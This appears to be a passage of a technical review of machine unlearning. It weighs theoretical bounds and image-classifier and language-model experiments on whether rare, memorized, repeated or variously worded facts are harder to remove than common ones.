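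Chang and Khanna's theorem about memorization is weaker than the simplified version of it, and it covers a small two-layer network. It compares data that are nearly all noise with data that are nearly all signal. The estimates of coherence in the two cases differ by at most a factor of two. Each estimate is also one upper bound divided by another, so the theorem doesn't establish which case has the higher coherence.

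They also trained image classifiers on ten classes of photographs with different amounts of added noise, then unlearned a tenth of the training set. After 450 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 5.6 with the most noise and 2.5 with the least, though results varied widely between runs. Because the noise was in the whole dataset, the experiment compares models that memorize more with models that memorize less, and doesn't test whether rare examples differ from common ones within one model.

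The larger difficulty is that Chang and Khanna use a weaker standard of success than retraining. They count unlearning as successful once the model has left its original minimum, while the retraining standard also requires it to match a model retrained without the deleted data. With the usual loss for classifiers, a loss of 5.6 means that the model typically gives the right label a probability of about 0.4%, when blind guessing among ten classes would give it 10%. A model retrained without those photographs would do much better. Making a model leave its original minimum could well be easy for a memorized example even if matching the retrained model is hard, so the two theories don't really contradict each other.

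Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, connect memorization to work under the retraining standard itself. Their method trains with noisy gradient descent, which adds random noise to every step, so that training produces a probability distribution over possible models. To unlearn, it continues the same noisy training on the retain set alone. They measure how far a distribution $\mu$ lies from a distribution $\nu$ by the Rényi divergence,

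$$D_\alpha(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \nu}\left[\left(\frac{\mu(w)}{\nu(w)}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

where $w$ stands for a model's weights. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and a larger $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on the models for which they differ most.

The argument uses two earlier results. In *Langevin Unlearning*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that continued noisy training on the retain set shrinks the divergence exponentially with the number of steps. The number of steps needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the starting divergence. Sepahvand and colleagues bound that starting divergence using *Gradients Look Alike*, in which Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) worked out how far including a single example can shift the trained model, called the example's *privacy loss*, $P(x, \alpha)$. The version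 that Sepahvand and colleagues use sums a quantity over all training steps. At each step, this quantity grows with the size of the example's gradient, which is how strongly the example pulls on the weights.

Together these give a number of steps $k$ that is enough to unlearn one example $x$:

$$k \ge A \ln\left(\frac{B\,P(x, 4\alpha) + C\,e_1}{\delta - e_2}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the divergence from the retrained model that the developer will accept, $e_1$ and $e_2$ measure how far ordinary training stops short of full convergence, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants that don't depend on the example. Because of the logarithm, large differences in privacy loss become modest differences in the number of steps needed. If $e_1$ is negligible, an example with 100 times the privacy loss needs about $4.6A$ more steps.

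Thudi and colleagues show that examples with many similar neighbors have lower privacy loss than outliers, because the training updates would have been much the same without them. Once a model has learned to predict "Paris" from other pages, one more page barely changes the weights, whereas the number 412 would keep changing them until the model had memorized it. Privacy loss also limits the memorization score, and Thudi and colleagues describe examples with very low privacy loss as already unlearned. This agrees with the table's column for deleting one document.

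The bound needs strong assumptions. The loss must be smooth and its gradients limited in size, both training and unlearning must add noise, and the developer must still have the retain set. It is also an upper bound, so a high privacy loss doesn't prove that an example will take long to unlearn. For neural networks, the guaranteed number of steps is too large to be useful in practice, as Chien and colleagues acknowledge. If the weights must stay within a distance of 1 from the origin and the noise at each step has a variance of 0.02, a constant in their worst-case bound is larger than $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. The guaranteed number of steps grows in proportion to that constant. They ran their own experiments on logistic regression, where a much tighter bound holds. One unlearning step was enough to remove one example, while retraining took 10,000 steps. For neural networks, examples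 can still be ranked by privacy loss, and Sepahvand and colleagues tested this ranking on image classifiers.

The main gap in comparing rare and common facts is that the bound covers only one example at a time. That is enough for the bell, whose weight has one source, and for a single page about Paris, but not for deleting every page about Paris. Sepahvand and colleagues tried the best available bound for groups and found that it gave the same value for forget sets that took different numbers of steps to unlearn. In the simpler setting of logistic regression, Chien and colleagues' bound on the starting divergence grows with the square of the number of examples deleted, so it is a million times larger for a thousand documents than for one. But it is equally large if those documents are about a thousand different things, so it doesn't depend on how common any fact is.

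The result also doesn't carry over directly to language models. Developers don't normally train them with added noise, and most unlearning methods increase the loss on the forget set, whereas the method the theory analyzes continues training on everything else. So even if a rare fact in a language model has a high privacy loss, gradient ascent or NPO may not need more steps to remove it.

### Deleting without the rest of the data

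The basic forms of gradient ascent and NPO use only the trained model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that this can be too little information for any method to work out what the retrained model would be.

Their simplest example is a learner that separates negative from positive points on a line by placing a boundary halfway between the largest negative point and the smallest positive one. Consider two small datasets:

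| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative point | −10 | −10 |
| Positive points | −9 and −9 | −9 and 10 |
| Boundary after training | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Boundary after retraining without one −9 | −9.5 | 0 |

An unlearning method that receives only the boundary, −9.5, and a request to delete one point at −9 can't distinguish between the two datasets. It has to respond the same way to both, but the correct answers are −9.5 and 0. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a single distribution of answers can't be close to two targets that are far apart.

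Radić and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the divergence. To rule out a trivial method that ignores its input and always returns the same model, they require that a request to delete nothing leave the model roughly unchanged. If such a request moves the boundary by no more than 4 units at least 99% of the time, then in this example the method can't guarantee a Rényi divergence at $\alpha = 2$ below about 3.2, where zero would be a perfect match. For support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, the two targets can be arbitrarily far apart, so no finite guarantee holds for every dataset, even when the request covers a single example.

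The two datasets in the table differ only in whether they contain another copy of the deleted point, which is the difference between common and rare by document count. A method that has the parish newsletter and a model that answers "412", but no access to the other documents, may be unable to determine whether one of them also gives the bell's weight. The retrained model may well still give the number if one does, but it shouldn't if none does.

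A model that stored its whole training set would avoid the problem, since the unlearning method could read off the remaining data and retrain. Radić and colleagues therefore ask how much a model has to store, using a similar learner that keeps only the leftmost positive point. If there are 1,024 possible positions for every training example, ordinary training leaves the model with 10 bits of information about its data. To support exact deletion of up to 100 examples, the model would have to memorize much more, at least 1,000 bits.

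It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The proof needs two datasets that produce the same or nearly the same model. A language model trained on one document containing a fact would probably differ from one trained on a thousand, if only in how confident its answers are, and that difference is a clue to the number of copies. Large models also memorize a lot of text, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use this. They don't measure how often the problem arises in practice or whether it is worse for rare facts. A developer who still has the training data can avoid the problem by searching for other copies. Someone who has only downloaded the model can't do that, and may not know whether the forget set was in the training data.

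The removal standard avoids the ambiguity because it requires removing the weight regardless of how many documents gave it. A method working from the newsletter alone would then have to remove the weight in every wording the model might use. Triantafillou and colleagues point to evidence that this often fails. After gradient ascent or NPO, models stopped producing the responses they had been trained to forget, but still produced paraphrases containing the same knowledge.

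## Experiments on image classifiers

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain, so a researcher can delete some photographs, train a second model without them and check whether an unlearned model matches it. Zhao and colleagues used this comparison in the first direct test of whether strongly memorized examples are harder to unlearn, and found that they were with most algorithms. But strongly memorized examples are easier to unlearn if success only means that the model gets the deleted photographs wrong. Much of the apparent disagreement among later experiments comes from these different definitions of success.

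### Photographs sorted by memorization

Zhao and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with 45,000 training images each. They sorted the images by memorization score and made three forget sets of 3,000: the images with the lowest scores, those with scores closest to 0.5, and those with the highest scores. They unlearned each set separately and compared the result with a model retrained without that set, using a combined score they call "tug-of-war":

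$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})(1-\Delta_{\text{test}}).$$

Each $\Delta$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model, on the forget set, the retain set or new test images. A perfect match scores 1. For example, after fine-tuning to unlearn the most memorized CIFAR-10 images, the model labeled 45.8% of them correctly, compared with 23.4% for the retrained model. It was also about one point less accurate than the retrained model on both the retain set and the test images, so its score was

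$$0.776 \times 0.990 \times 0.990 \approx 0.76.$$

Because the differences are absolute, a model that forgets too much loses as many points as one that forgets too little.

Fine-tuning here means further training on the retain set alone. The other main algorithms were gradient difference (which papers on image classifiers often call NegGrad+), SCRUB, random labeling and SalUn. SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set. Random labeling trains the model on random labels for the forget set, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those images.

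| Algorithm | CIFAR-10: low | middle | high | CIFAR-100: low | middle | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| SCRUB | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Random labeling | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

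Much of this pattern comes from where the original model started, shown in the top row. On the least memorized images, it already matched the retrained model almost perfectly, and no algorithm clearly improved on leaving it alone. On the most memorized images, it started very far from the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning then covered about 69% of the distance to a perfect score on these images, compared with 58% on the middle set. On CIFAR-100, gradient difference covered 89% on the most memorized images and 83% on the middle set. The algorithms made no less progress on the most memorized images, which ended up further from the target mainly because they started further from it.

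SalUn and random labeling broke the pattern on CIFAR-10, where they did best on the most memorized images. The accuracies on the forget set show why:

| CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forget set (%) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 99.7 | 73.6 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.2 | 82.9 | 45.8 |
| Gradient difference | 98.3 | 88.1 | 48.4 |
| SalUn | 81.3 | 51.1 | 32.3 |
| Random labeling | 86.7 | 36.2 | 22.7 |

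These two algorithms force the model to give wrong answers. This roughly matches what a retrained model would do on images it would also get wrong, but not on a typical cat, which it would still recognize. Both algorithms followed the usual pattern on CIFAR-100, so the exception may depend on the dataset or the settings.

The second table also shows that the order of difficulty would reverse if the goal were to make the model fail on the deleted images, with typical images by far the harder case. After every algorithm on both datasets, accuracy was higher on the least memorized set than on the most memorized one. Zhao and colleagues also tried unlearning a mixed forget set in stages, and found it hard to lower accuracy on the typical images and keep it low. SalUn lowered it in the first stage, but accuracy recovered while the algorithm was working on the other images.

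No single algorithm suits both kinds of data. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues combined 1,000 images from each level of memorization into one forget set. The best algorithm they applied to the whole set at once scored 0.85. A method that left the least memorized images alone, fine-tuned the model to forget the middle group, and then used SalUn on the most memorized group scored 0.97. Splitting the set at random usually made the results worse, so the improvement came from sorting the images by memorization.

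### Entanglement

It is hard to make a model forget typical images partly because so many similar images remain in the retain set. An ordinary cat photo in the forget set produces internal activations close to those of thousands of cat photos in the retain set. An update that stops the model from labeling that photo "cat" will tend to affect the retained photos too, and training on the retained photos will tend to undo the update. Both effects should be weaker for an unusual photo, because fewer retained photos produce similar activations.

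Zhao and colleagues call this overlap *entanglement*. They take the activations $\phi$ from the layer just before the classification, and compare how spread out each set is with how far apart the two averages are:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}(\phi_i - \mu_R)^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}(\phi_j - \mu_S)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_R - \mu)^2 + (\mu_S - \mu)^2\right]}.$$

Here $R$ is the retain set, $S$ is the forget set, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are their average activations, and $\mu$ is the average over all the training data. A high entanglement score means that the sets overlap. To vary this score, the researchers chose 3,000 images at different distances from the overall average. On CIFAR-10, the score for random labeling fell from 0.77 with the least entangled set to 0.44 with the most entangled one, while SCRUB's score barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.92.

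This experiment doesn't isolate entanglement, though. The average memorization score also rose, from 0.08 in the least entangled set to 0.39 in the most entangled one, and even the score of the model with no unlearning fell from 0.94 to 0.76. To explain the results of the algorithms that use wrong labels, Zhao and colleagues suggest that neighboring images in the retain set get wrong labels too. That doesn't fit SalUn on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on the retain set was almost 100% in the most entangled case, and it lost points mainly because it labeled only 41% of the forget set correctly, compared with 77% for the retrained model.

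The formula can also give an infinite score to sets that don't overlap. This happens when half of the forget set lies far to the left of the retain set and the other half equally far to the right, because the two sets then have the same average. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) therefore added a measure based on how far one set of activations must be moved to match the other, which takes account of each set's shape. Within classes, it gave 59.6 for the least memorized images and 51.2 for the most memorized, with higher values meaning more entanglement. The original formula also gave the least memorized set a higher score than the most memorized one on both CIFAR datasets, although the middle set scored highest. Typical data therefore seem to be more entangled than the most memorized data.

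How much this matters depends on the standard for unlearning. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that several parties train together without pooling their data. When one party withdrew and they retrained the model without its images, the new model misclassified only a small subset of those images. They argue that unlearning should leave the shared information in place, since the remaining parties' data also support it. This is correct under the retraining standard, where entanglement matters mostly because algorithms that remove too much also damage what the model should keep. The removal standard, however, requires the shared information to be removed.

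### Privacy loss and sharpness

Sepahvand and colleagues measured how long unlearning takes, whereas the tug-of-war score evaluates only the final model. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by privacy loss, a bound on how much one example can change the trained model, and made five forget sets of 1,000 images from different parts of the ranking. They then fine-tuned on the retain set and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until the model came within 5% of a retrained one. Sets with higher privacy loss took longer to unlearn, whether the researchers compared the models by accuracy on the forget set, by membership inference or by traces of noise planted in the forget images.

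The result also held for photographs of house numbers, for a different type of network and for L1-sparse, a version of fine-tuning that pushes weights toward zero. Privacy loss predicted difficulty better than a model's average confidence in the right label during training, which Zhao and colleagues had used as an easily computed substitute for memorization scores. When Sepahvand and colleagues picked the most difficult 600, 1,000 or 2,000 images by each measure, those with the highest privacy loss took longest to unlearn. The differences started to fade with forget sets of 10,000, probably because large sets have more similar averages.

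This supports the view that memorized examples take more work to unlearn, but only for methods that train on the retain set and rely on the model forgetting the forget set in the process. Sepahvand and colleagues didn't test gradient ascent or any other method that actively raises the loss on the forget set. Chang and Khanna predict that memorization makes forgetting easier with those methods.

Tang and Khanna did test such methods while studying sharpness-aware minimization. This way of training looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly, and earlier work had found that it reduces memorization of noisy data. They sorted images from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by memorization score and unlearned about 5% of the training set at a time. On ImageNet with standard training, gradient difference scored 89 out of 100 on the least memorized images and 79 on the most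 memorized. SalUn followed the usual pattern here, scoring 95 and 45.

The results on CIFAR-100 were less regular. SCRUB scored only 13 on the least memorized images and 58 on the most memorized. But Tang and Khanna changed the tug-of-war score so that it no longer penalizes forgetting too much. A retrained model gets nearly all of the least memorized images right, so an unlearned model can hardly do better on them, and the forgetting part of the score cannot fall much below its normal value. The 13 must therefore reflect lower accuracy on the retain set and the test images. The score rose to 98 when they ran SCRUB with a sharpness-aware optimizer, so the low score was due to the original optimizer setting and is not evidence that typical images resist unlearning.

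Sharpness-aware training of the original model gave mixed results. For gradient difference on the most memorized CIFAR-100 images, one version lowered the score from 78 to 68 and another raised it to 79. Separating forgetting from retention helped more. Sharp MinMax, the paper's own method, sets aside some of the weights for forgetting and makes them fit the forget set as narrowly as possible, while the other weights learn the retain set. On the most memorized ImageNet images, it scored up to 87, compared with 79 for gradient difference. Highly memorized images may therefore be harder for current algorithms to remove without being inherently hard to remove.

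### Deleting one image at a time

Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-Level Difficulty*, deleted single images from classifiers of house numbers, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and looked for factors that predict how hard an image is to unlearn. One factor is called "resistance to membership inference attack". Typical images tend to resist these attacks, so the name at first seems to suggest that they are harder to unlearn than unusual ones.

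Rizwan and colleagues ran the attack after unlearning and counted it as successful if it classified the deleted image as one the model had never trained on. The images that were harder to unlearn were those the attack still classified as training data. This link was noisy for the gradient-based methods and absent for SCRUB. It is also close to true by definition, because the attack relies on the model's confidence, and an image that the model still labels confidently will look like training data. To learn whether typical images are harder to unlearn, they would have had to run the attack on the original model and check whether an image's resistance to it predicted how hard that image was to unlearn.

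A comparison with a retrained model would matter here too. When Zhao and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model retrained without the least memorized images, the attacker classified 99% of those images as training data. By the test that Rizwan and colleagues used, the retrained model would have failed to forget nearly all of these images, even though it was never trained on them.

Their measure of difficulty has the same limitation. It combines how far the probability of the right label falls on the deleted image with how little the model changes on test images, and doesn't involve a retrained model. In practice, it mostly measures collateral damage. For gradient ascent on house numbers, its rank correlation with test accuracy was above 0.99, but its correlation with the change on the deleted image was only 0.36. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the factors don't depend on the algorithm,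 but the results for SalUn fit that conclusion poorly. With SalUn, the measure's correlation with test accuracy was 0.25 on house numbers and −0.33 on CIFAR-10.

If an ordinary cat image has a memorization score of zero, leaving the model unchanged is a perfect result by Zhao and colleagues' measure but a failure by Rizwan and colleagues', because the cat's label is as probable as before. The studies therefore measure different things and don't contradict each other. Rizwan and colleagues also don't show that typical images are harder to unlearn by their own measure, since they found no correlation between difficulty and an image's similarity to the rest of the training data.

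They also criticize the earlier work for averaging activations, and this objection is sound for the reason given above. Their other objection, that memorization strength depends on the unlearning algorithm, seems mistaken because computing the memorization score involves no unlearning.

### From photographs to facts

Researchers can measure the effect of deleting a set of photographs by comparing the result with a model retrained without them. It is harder to tell which property of the photographs causes the effect, because memorization scores were not assigned at random and the highly memorized images are a mixed group. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model labeled only 2.6% of the most memorized images correctly, compared with 74% of test images. Most of these memorized images must have labels that contradict the patterns in the other data. The weight of the village bell is impossible to predict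 from other data but does not contradict them, so experiments on strange photographs may provide little evidence about how hard it is to remove.

The comparison with language models is even weaker for common examples. Zhao and colleagues deleted typical cat images while thousands of other cat images stayed in the training data, which is like deleting a few of the pages that name Paris as the capital of France. Deleting the fact everywhere would be more like deleting every cat image. A model retrained without any cat images would never answer "cat", so accuracy on the least memorized ones, which needed no unlearning in the experiment, would have to fall from nearly 100% to zero.

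That comparison also can't test the effect of wording, because a classifier only assigns labels to images, whereas a language model can fail on one question about a fact and still answer another. Difficulty also varies between examples in language models. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a forget set chosen to be hard lowered unlearning efficacy by 14.1 points on average. But they chose the set by the pathways the model uses internally, so the result doesn't show whether the hard facts were rare or common in the training data.

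## Experiments that control how often a language model sees a text

A researcher who plants texts in a language model's training data can choose at random which ones to repeat, and how often. On average, the repeated texts then differ from the others only in how often the model saw them, whereas strongly memorized photographs differ from typical ones in many ways. The few experiments that have combined controlled repetition with unlearning suggest that repetition makes a fact harder to remove. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the repeated facts usually also appeared in new wordings, and the model had often seen even the "rare" facts many times.

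### How repetition builds recall

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, mostly web text. For each combination, they trained a standard model on web text alone and a second model on web text plus planted book passages, invented biographies and test questions. They planted most of these texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, assigning the counts at random. To keep the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 web documents that matched a planted text.

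Models trained on 100 billion tokens did measurably better on a set of factual questions if each question had appeared just once in training with its answer. That is an average, so it doesn't mean that a model could recall any particular answer. Reliable recall took more copies and depended on the prompt. After 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could almost always pick a missing detail from a list of candidates if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it was much less accurate if the prompt gave only the person's name. Results for occupations, email addresses and ID numbers also differed from those for other details, so a model may memorize one fact from a document and miss another.

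The number of copies a model needs to learn a fact varies with the size of the model and the corpus. Larger models needed fewer copies than smaller ones, and the same number of copies produced weaker memorization in the larger corpus. The final model had not memorized planted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized texts that appeared only in the last quarter more than texts spread over the whole run. A model trained on the parish newsletter early has therefore probably already lost the fact of the bell's weight, while one trained on it near the end may still have it.

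These numbers are hard to apply to commercial models. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the smaller Hubble corpus. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in that corpus would correspond to 2,400 in Llama 3's. But the largest commercial models have many more parameters than the Hubble models, which would lower that number.

Varied wording also helps recall, at least for biographies. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrases instead of exact copies. At high counts, it was better at producing a person's details from the name alone. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) measured a similar effect by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 862 facts about invented people, with either one sentence per fact or three. On the sentences it had trained on, the model gave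 the right word an average probability of 0.95 with one wording and 0.92 with three. On new sentences stating the same facts, the figures were 0.47 and 0.68, so a model can fit a sentence almost perfectly and still do poorly when the wording changes.

However, training on paraphrases doesn't always teach a model to use a fact in other forms. The Hubble models failed multiple-choice exam questions that they had seen only in paraphrase. On a test of what pronouns refer to, they did worse on questions they had seen in a different format than on questions they had never seen. A model that learned a rare fact from one sentence may therefore recall it only when the prompt resembles that sentence. If a tester words the prompt differently, the model may seem to have forgotten the fact before any unlearning.

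### Unlearning invented biographies

Krishnan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of repeated and unrepeated facts. They invented 10,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. They turned these facts into six-sentence biographies, using 50 templates for each kind of fact, and wrote six questions about each person. Half of the people formed the retain set, and the rest formed three groups of about 1,670. Biographies in the high-count group appeared ten times, each time in newly drawn templates, and those in the low-count group appeared once. The researchers used the third group to measure collateral damage.

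The researchers trained models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters from scratch, for 100 passes through the data. The training data included every biography but only the retain set's questions, so the models had to extract facts from the biographies to answer questions about anyone else. They learned to do this sooner for the high-count group, but by the end of training they scored about 80% on questions about every group and close to 99% on completing biographies.

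Krishnan and colleagues then used only the questions for unlearning. They lowered the probability of the right answers for one group while continuing to train on the same kind of question about the retain set. Afterwards they tested the models by asking the questions and by having them complete biography sentences that stopped just before the fact.

In the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups, so this test showed no effect of repetition. Biography completion, however, stayed about 20 points higher for the high-count group. The model could no longer answer most questions about these people correctly, but it kept more of the underlying information about them than about the low-count group. A model retrained without the biographies would fail both tests, so neither group met the retraining standard, though the low-count group came closer.

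For the other people, whose facts should have been unaffected, question accuracy also fell by 25%, while biography completion fell by 10%. Unlearning on questions seems to weaken question answering in general, as well as the targeted facts, so the completion test is the better measure of what the model still knows.

The high-count group was harder to unlearn at every model size, under both gradient ascent and SimNPO, when the researchers averaged over four kinds of fact and three runs. The two tests also diverged more in larger models, which suppressed the answers more thoroughly but completed more of the biographies. The researchers take this as a sign that complete removal gets harder as models grow. They may be right, but some of the apparent effect of size could come from the unlearning settings. For the 124- and 210-million-parameter models, they used less than half the learning rate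 they used for the smaller ones and put slightly more weight on protecting the retain set.

*Refusal training*, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" to the questions in the forget set, was the exception. Biography completion stayed at 98% or higher for both groups. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorized the new response, which they had never seen in their original training. An evaluator who only asked questions might count this as successful unlearning, even though the models retained almost all the information, both frequent and rare.

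The extra wordings in the high-count group could also explain why the model completed that group's biographies better. A model recalls a fact more easily from a new prompt when it was trained on varied sentences stating that fact, and the completion test used newly drawn templates.

### Random strings and ordinary sentences

Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, varied both how often a text was repeated and how unusual it was. They trained a 220-million-parameter model to translate between English and German. They added 512 random ten-character strings to its training data once each, another 512 ten times each and a third 512 a hundred times each. They did the same with three sets of ordinary sentence pairs. The model made little more than one pass through its data, so a text added once was seen only about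 once, unlike the low-count biographies.

They then unlearned one set at a time by gradient ascent, without protecting other data, and compared the result with a reference model that had trained on none of the planted texts. Their measure starts from how surprising a text $x$ is to a model $\theta$, relative to $n$ similar texts $r_j$ that were never in training:

$$g(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{L(\theta,x)}{L(\theta,x)+L(\theta,r_j)}.$$

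Here $L$ is the loss, which is high for a surprising text. If the model finds $x$ as surprising as the other texts, $g$ is about one half, and if its loss on $x$ is a third of its loss on them, $g$ is one quarter. *Generalized exposure* is the difference between the reference model and the unlearned one,

$$\log_2 g(x;\theta_{\text{reference}}) - \log_2 g(x;\theta_{\text{unlearned}}),$$

with each $g$ averaged over training runs where possible. A fall from one half to one quarter gives an exposure of 1. Zero means that the two models agree on this measure, and a negative value means that unlearning has gone too far.

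Unlearning the random strings took more steps but did less damage to the model. After one pass through the forget set, which took 16 steps, their average exposure was still above 1 and translation quality had hardly changed. With the ordinary sentences, exposure and translation quality both dropped much faster. Which kind of text is harder to unlearn therefore depends on whether difficulty is measured in steps or in damage to translation quality. The greater damage from unlearning ordinary sentences fits the idea that typical data are more entangled with what the model should keep.

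When Baluta and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn sentences the model had seen a hundred times, the exposure of similar sentences in the training data also fell, although they hadn't targeted those. Similar sentences from outside the training data were almost unaffected. Gradient ascent therefore seems to have erased memories of the similar training sentences, not just made that type of sentence less likely.

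Sentences repeated more often had higher exposure before unlearning, so they started further from the reference model. To check that this wasn't due to the particular sentences, the researchers trained a second model with the counts reassigned among the same sentences and found the same pattern. Too many unlearning steps drove exposure below zero, so they suggest stopping early. Using the same number of steps for every text would therefore leave some too well remembered and push the exposure of others too low.

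One of their findings is easy to misread. They report that "difficulty" was only weakly related to memorization for sentences seen once, and strongly related for repeated ones. Difficulty here means how badly the reference model predicts a sentence, not how hard the sentence is to unlearn. Their definition of memorization is close to this difficulty minus the trained model's loss:

$$\text{memorization} \approx L(\theta_{\text{reference}}, x) - L(\theta_{\text{trained}}, x).$$

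The relationship between difficulty and memorization is stronger for repeated sentences largely because memorization is calculated by subtracting the trained model's loss from the reference model's loss. Suppose the reference model's loss is 30 on one sentence and 60 on another. If a hundred repetitions bring the trained model's loss down to 3 on both, their memorization is 27 and 57, which closely tracks their difficulty. After one exposure, the losses might be 29 and 58.5, so memorization is only 1 and 1.5, and small random differences in training could easily reverse the order.

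Harder-to-predict sentences had a slightly better trade-off between unlearning and translation quality. This result doesn't support the view that removing an unusual text must do more damage. The paper states, when introducing its experiments, that unlearning more difficult examples does more damage, but its detailed results suggest the opposite.

### Varying the wording

Wu and colleagues tested wording directly by choosing which facts had one sentence in the fine-tuning data and which had three. They used their 862 facts about invented people and an expanded version of TOFU. Besides gradient ascent, they tried a *task vector* method, which trains a copy of the model to overfit the forget set and then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction:

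$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta - \alpha(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta).$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives stronger unlearning. The unlearning texts were new wordings of the target facts, so neither method trained on the original sentences.

As unlearning grew stronger, the researchers recorded how much of its initial probability the model still gave to the forget facts and to the retain facts. They turned the resulting curve into a score. It is 0.5 if both kinds of fact fade at the same rate, and would be 1 if the model lost all the forget facts before losing any others. These are the scores for gradient ascent with one new wording per fact:

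| Model and facts | One wording for all | Three for forget set only | Three for retain set only | Three for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, invented people | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B, invented people | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B, invented people | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, TOFU | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B, TOFU | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

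Using three wordings in the forget set alone made unlearning less selective in 19 of the 20 comparisons across models, datasets and methods. But most of the differences were modest, and none of the methods did well in absolute terms. When Llama 2's average probability for the forget facts about invented people had fallen to 0.1, its probability for the facts it should have kept had fallen from about 0.47 to 0.16. With three wordings in the forget set, its probability for the facts it should have kept was 0.12 at the same point.

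In the paper's first version, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) compared only models trained on one wording of every fact with models trained on several wordings of every fact, and concluded that paraphrasing helps unlearning. That conclusion was incomplete, because the later comparisons show that extra wordings protect whichever facts have them. When every fact has them, the benefit to the retain set slightly outweighs the harm to unlearning. The second column of scores, where the target has more wordings than its neighbors, is the closest match to common knowledge in a model that also holds rarer facts, and unlearning is harder in that case.

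This experiment has the same problem as the invented biographies, in reverse. Every model was trained for the same number of passes through its data, so facts with three wordings also got three times the exposure. To separate wording from repetition, an experiment would have to present one group of facts by repeating the same sentence three times and another group by using three different sentences once each. The Hubble models make this possible without more pretraining, since some were trained on exact copies of a biography and others on paraphrases.

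The other content in a passage mattered more than the number of wordings. When Wu and colleagues wrote everything about a person into one paragraph and then tried to unlearn single facts by gradient ascent, the score fell to 0.50 for Llama 2 and 0.47 for Gemma 2. The models forgot facts they should have kept about as fast as they forgot the targets. The scores rose to 0.61 and 0.57 when each fact had its own sentence within the paragraph. A dangerous measurement usually appears in a paper full of harmless chemistry, often in the same sentence as harmless facts. If these results carry over, such a measurement could be hard to remove without also removing the harmless chemistry, even if it appeared only once.

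### Difficulty at equal exposure

Exposure and wording don't account for all the variation. TOFU's standard training data include each question and answer once per pass, yet Cheng and colleagues found that models unlearn some of its facts much better than others. They looked for the cause in a model's *circuits*, the connections between its internal components that matter most for a given answer.

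They first searched for facts on which the loss rose most after unlearning and facts on which it stayed low, and recorded the circuits behind each kind. They then scored every other fact by how closely its circuit resembled the easy pattern, $s_E$, and the hard one, $s_H$:

$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

A fact with similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one would score 0.33, toward the easy end. Average efficacy across four unlearning methods was 57.8 out of 100 on the usual forget set, 61.1 on a set of low-scoring facts and 43.7 on a set of high-scoring facts. Unlearning the high-scoring set also caused more collateral damage.

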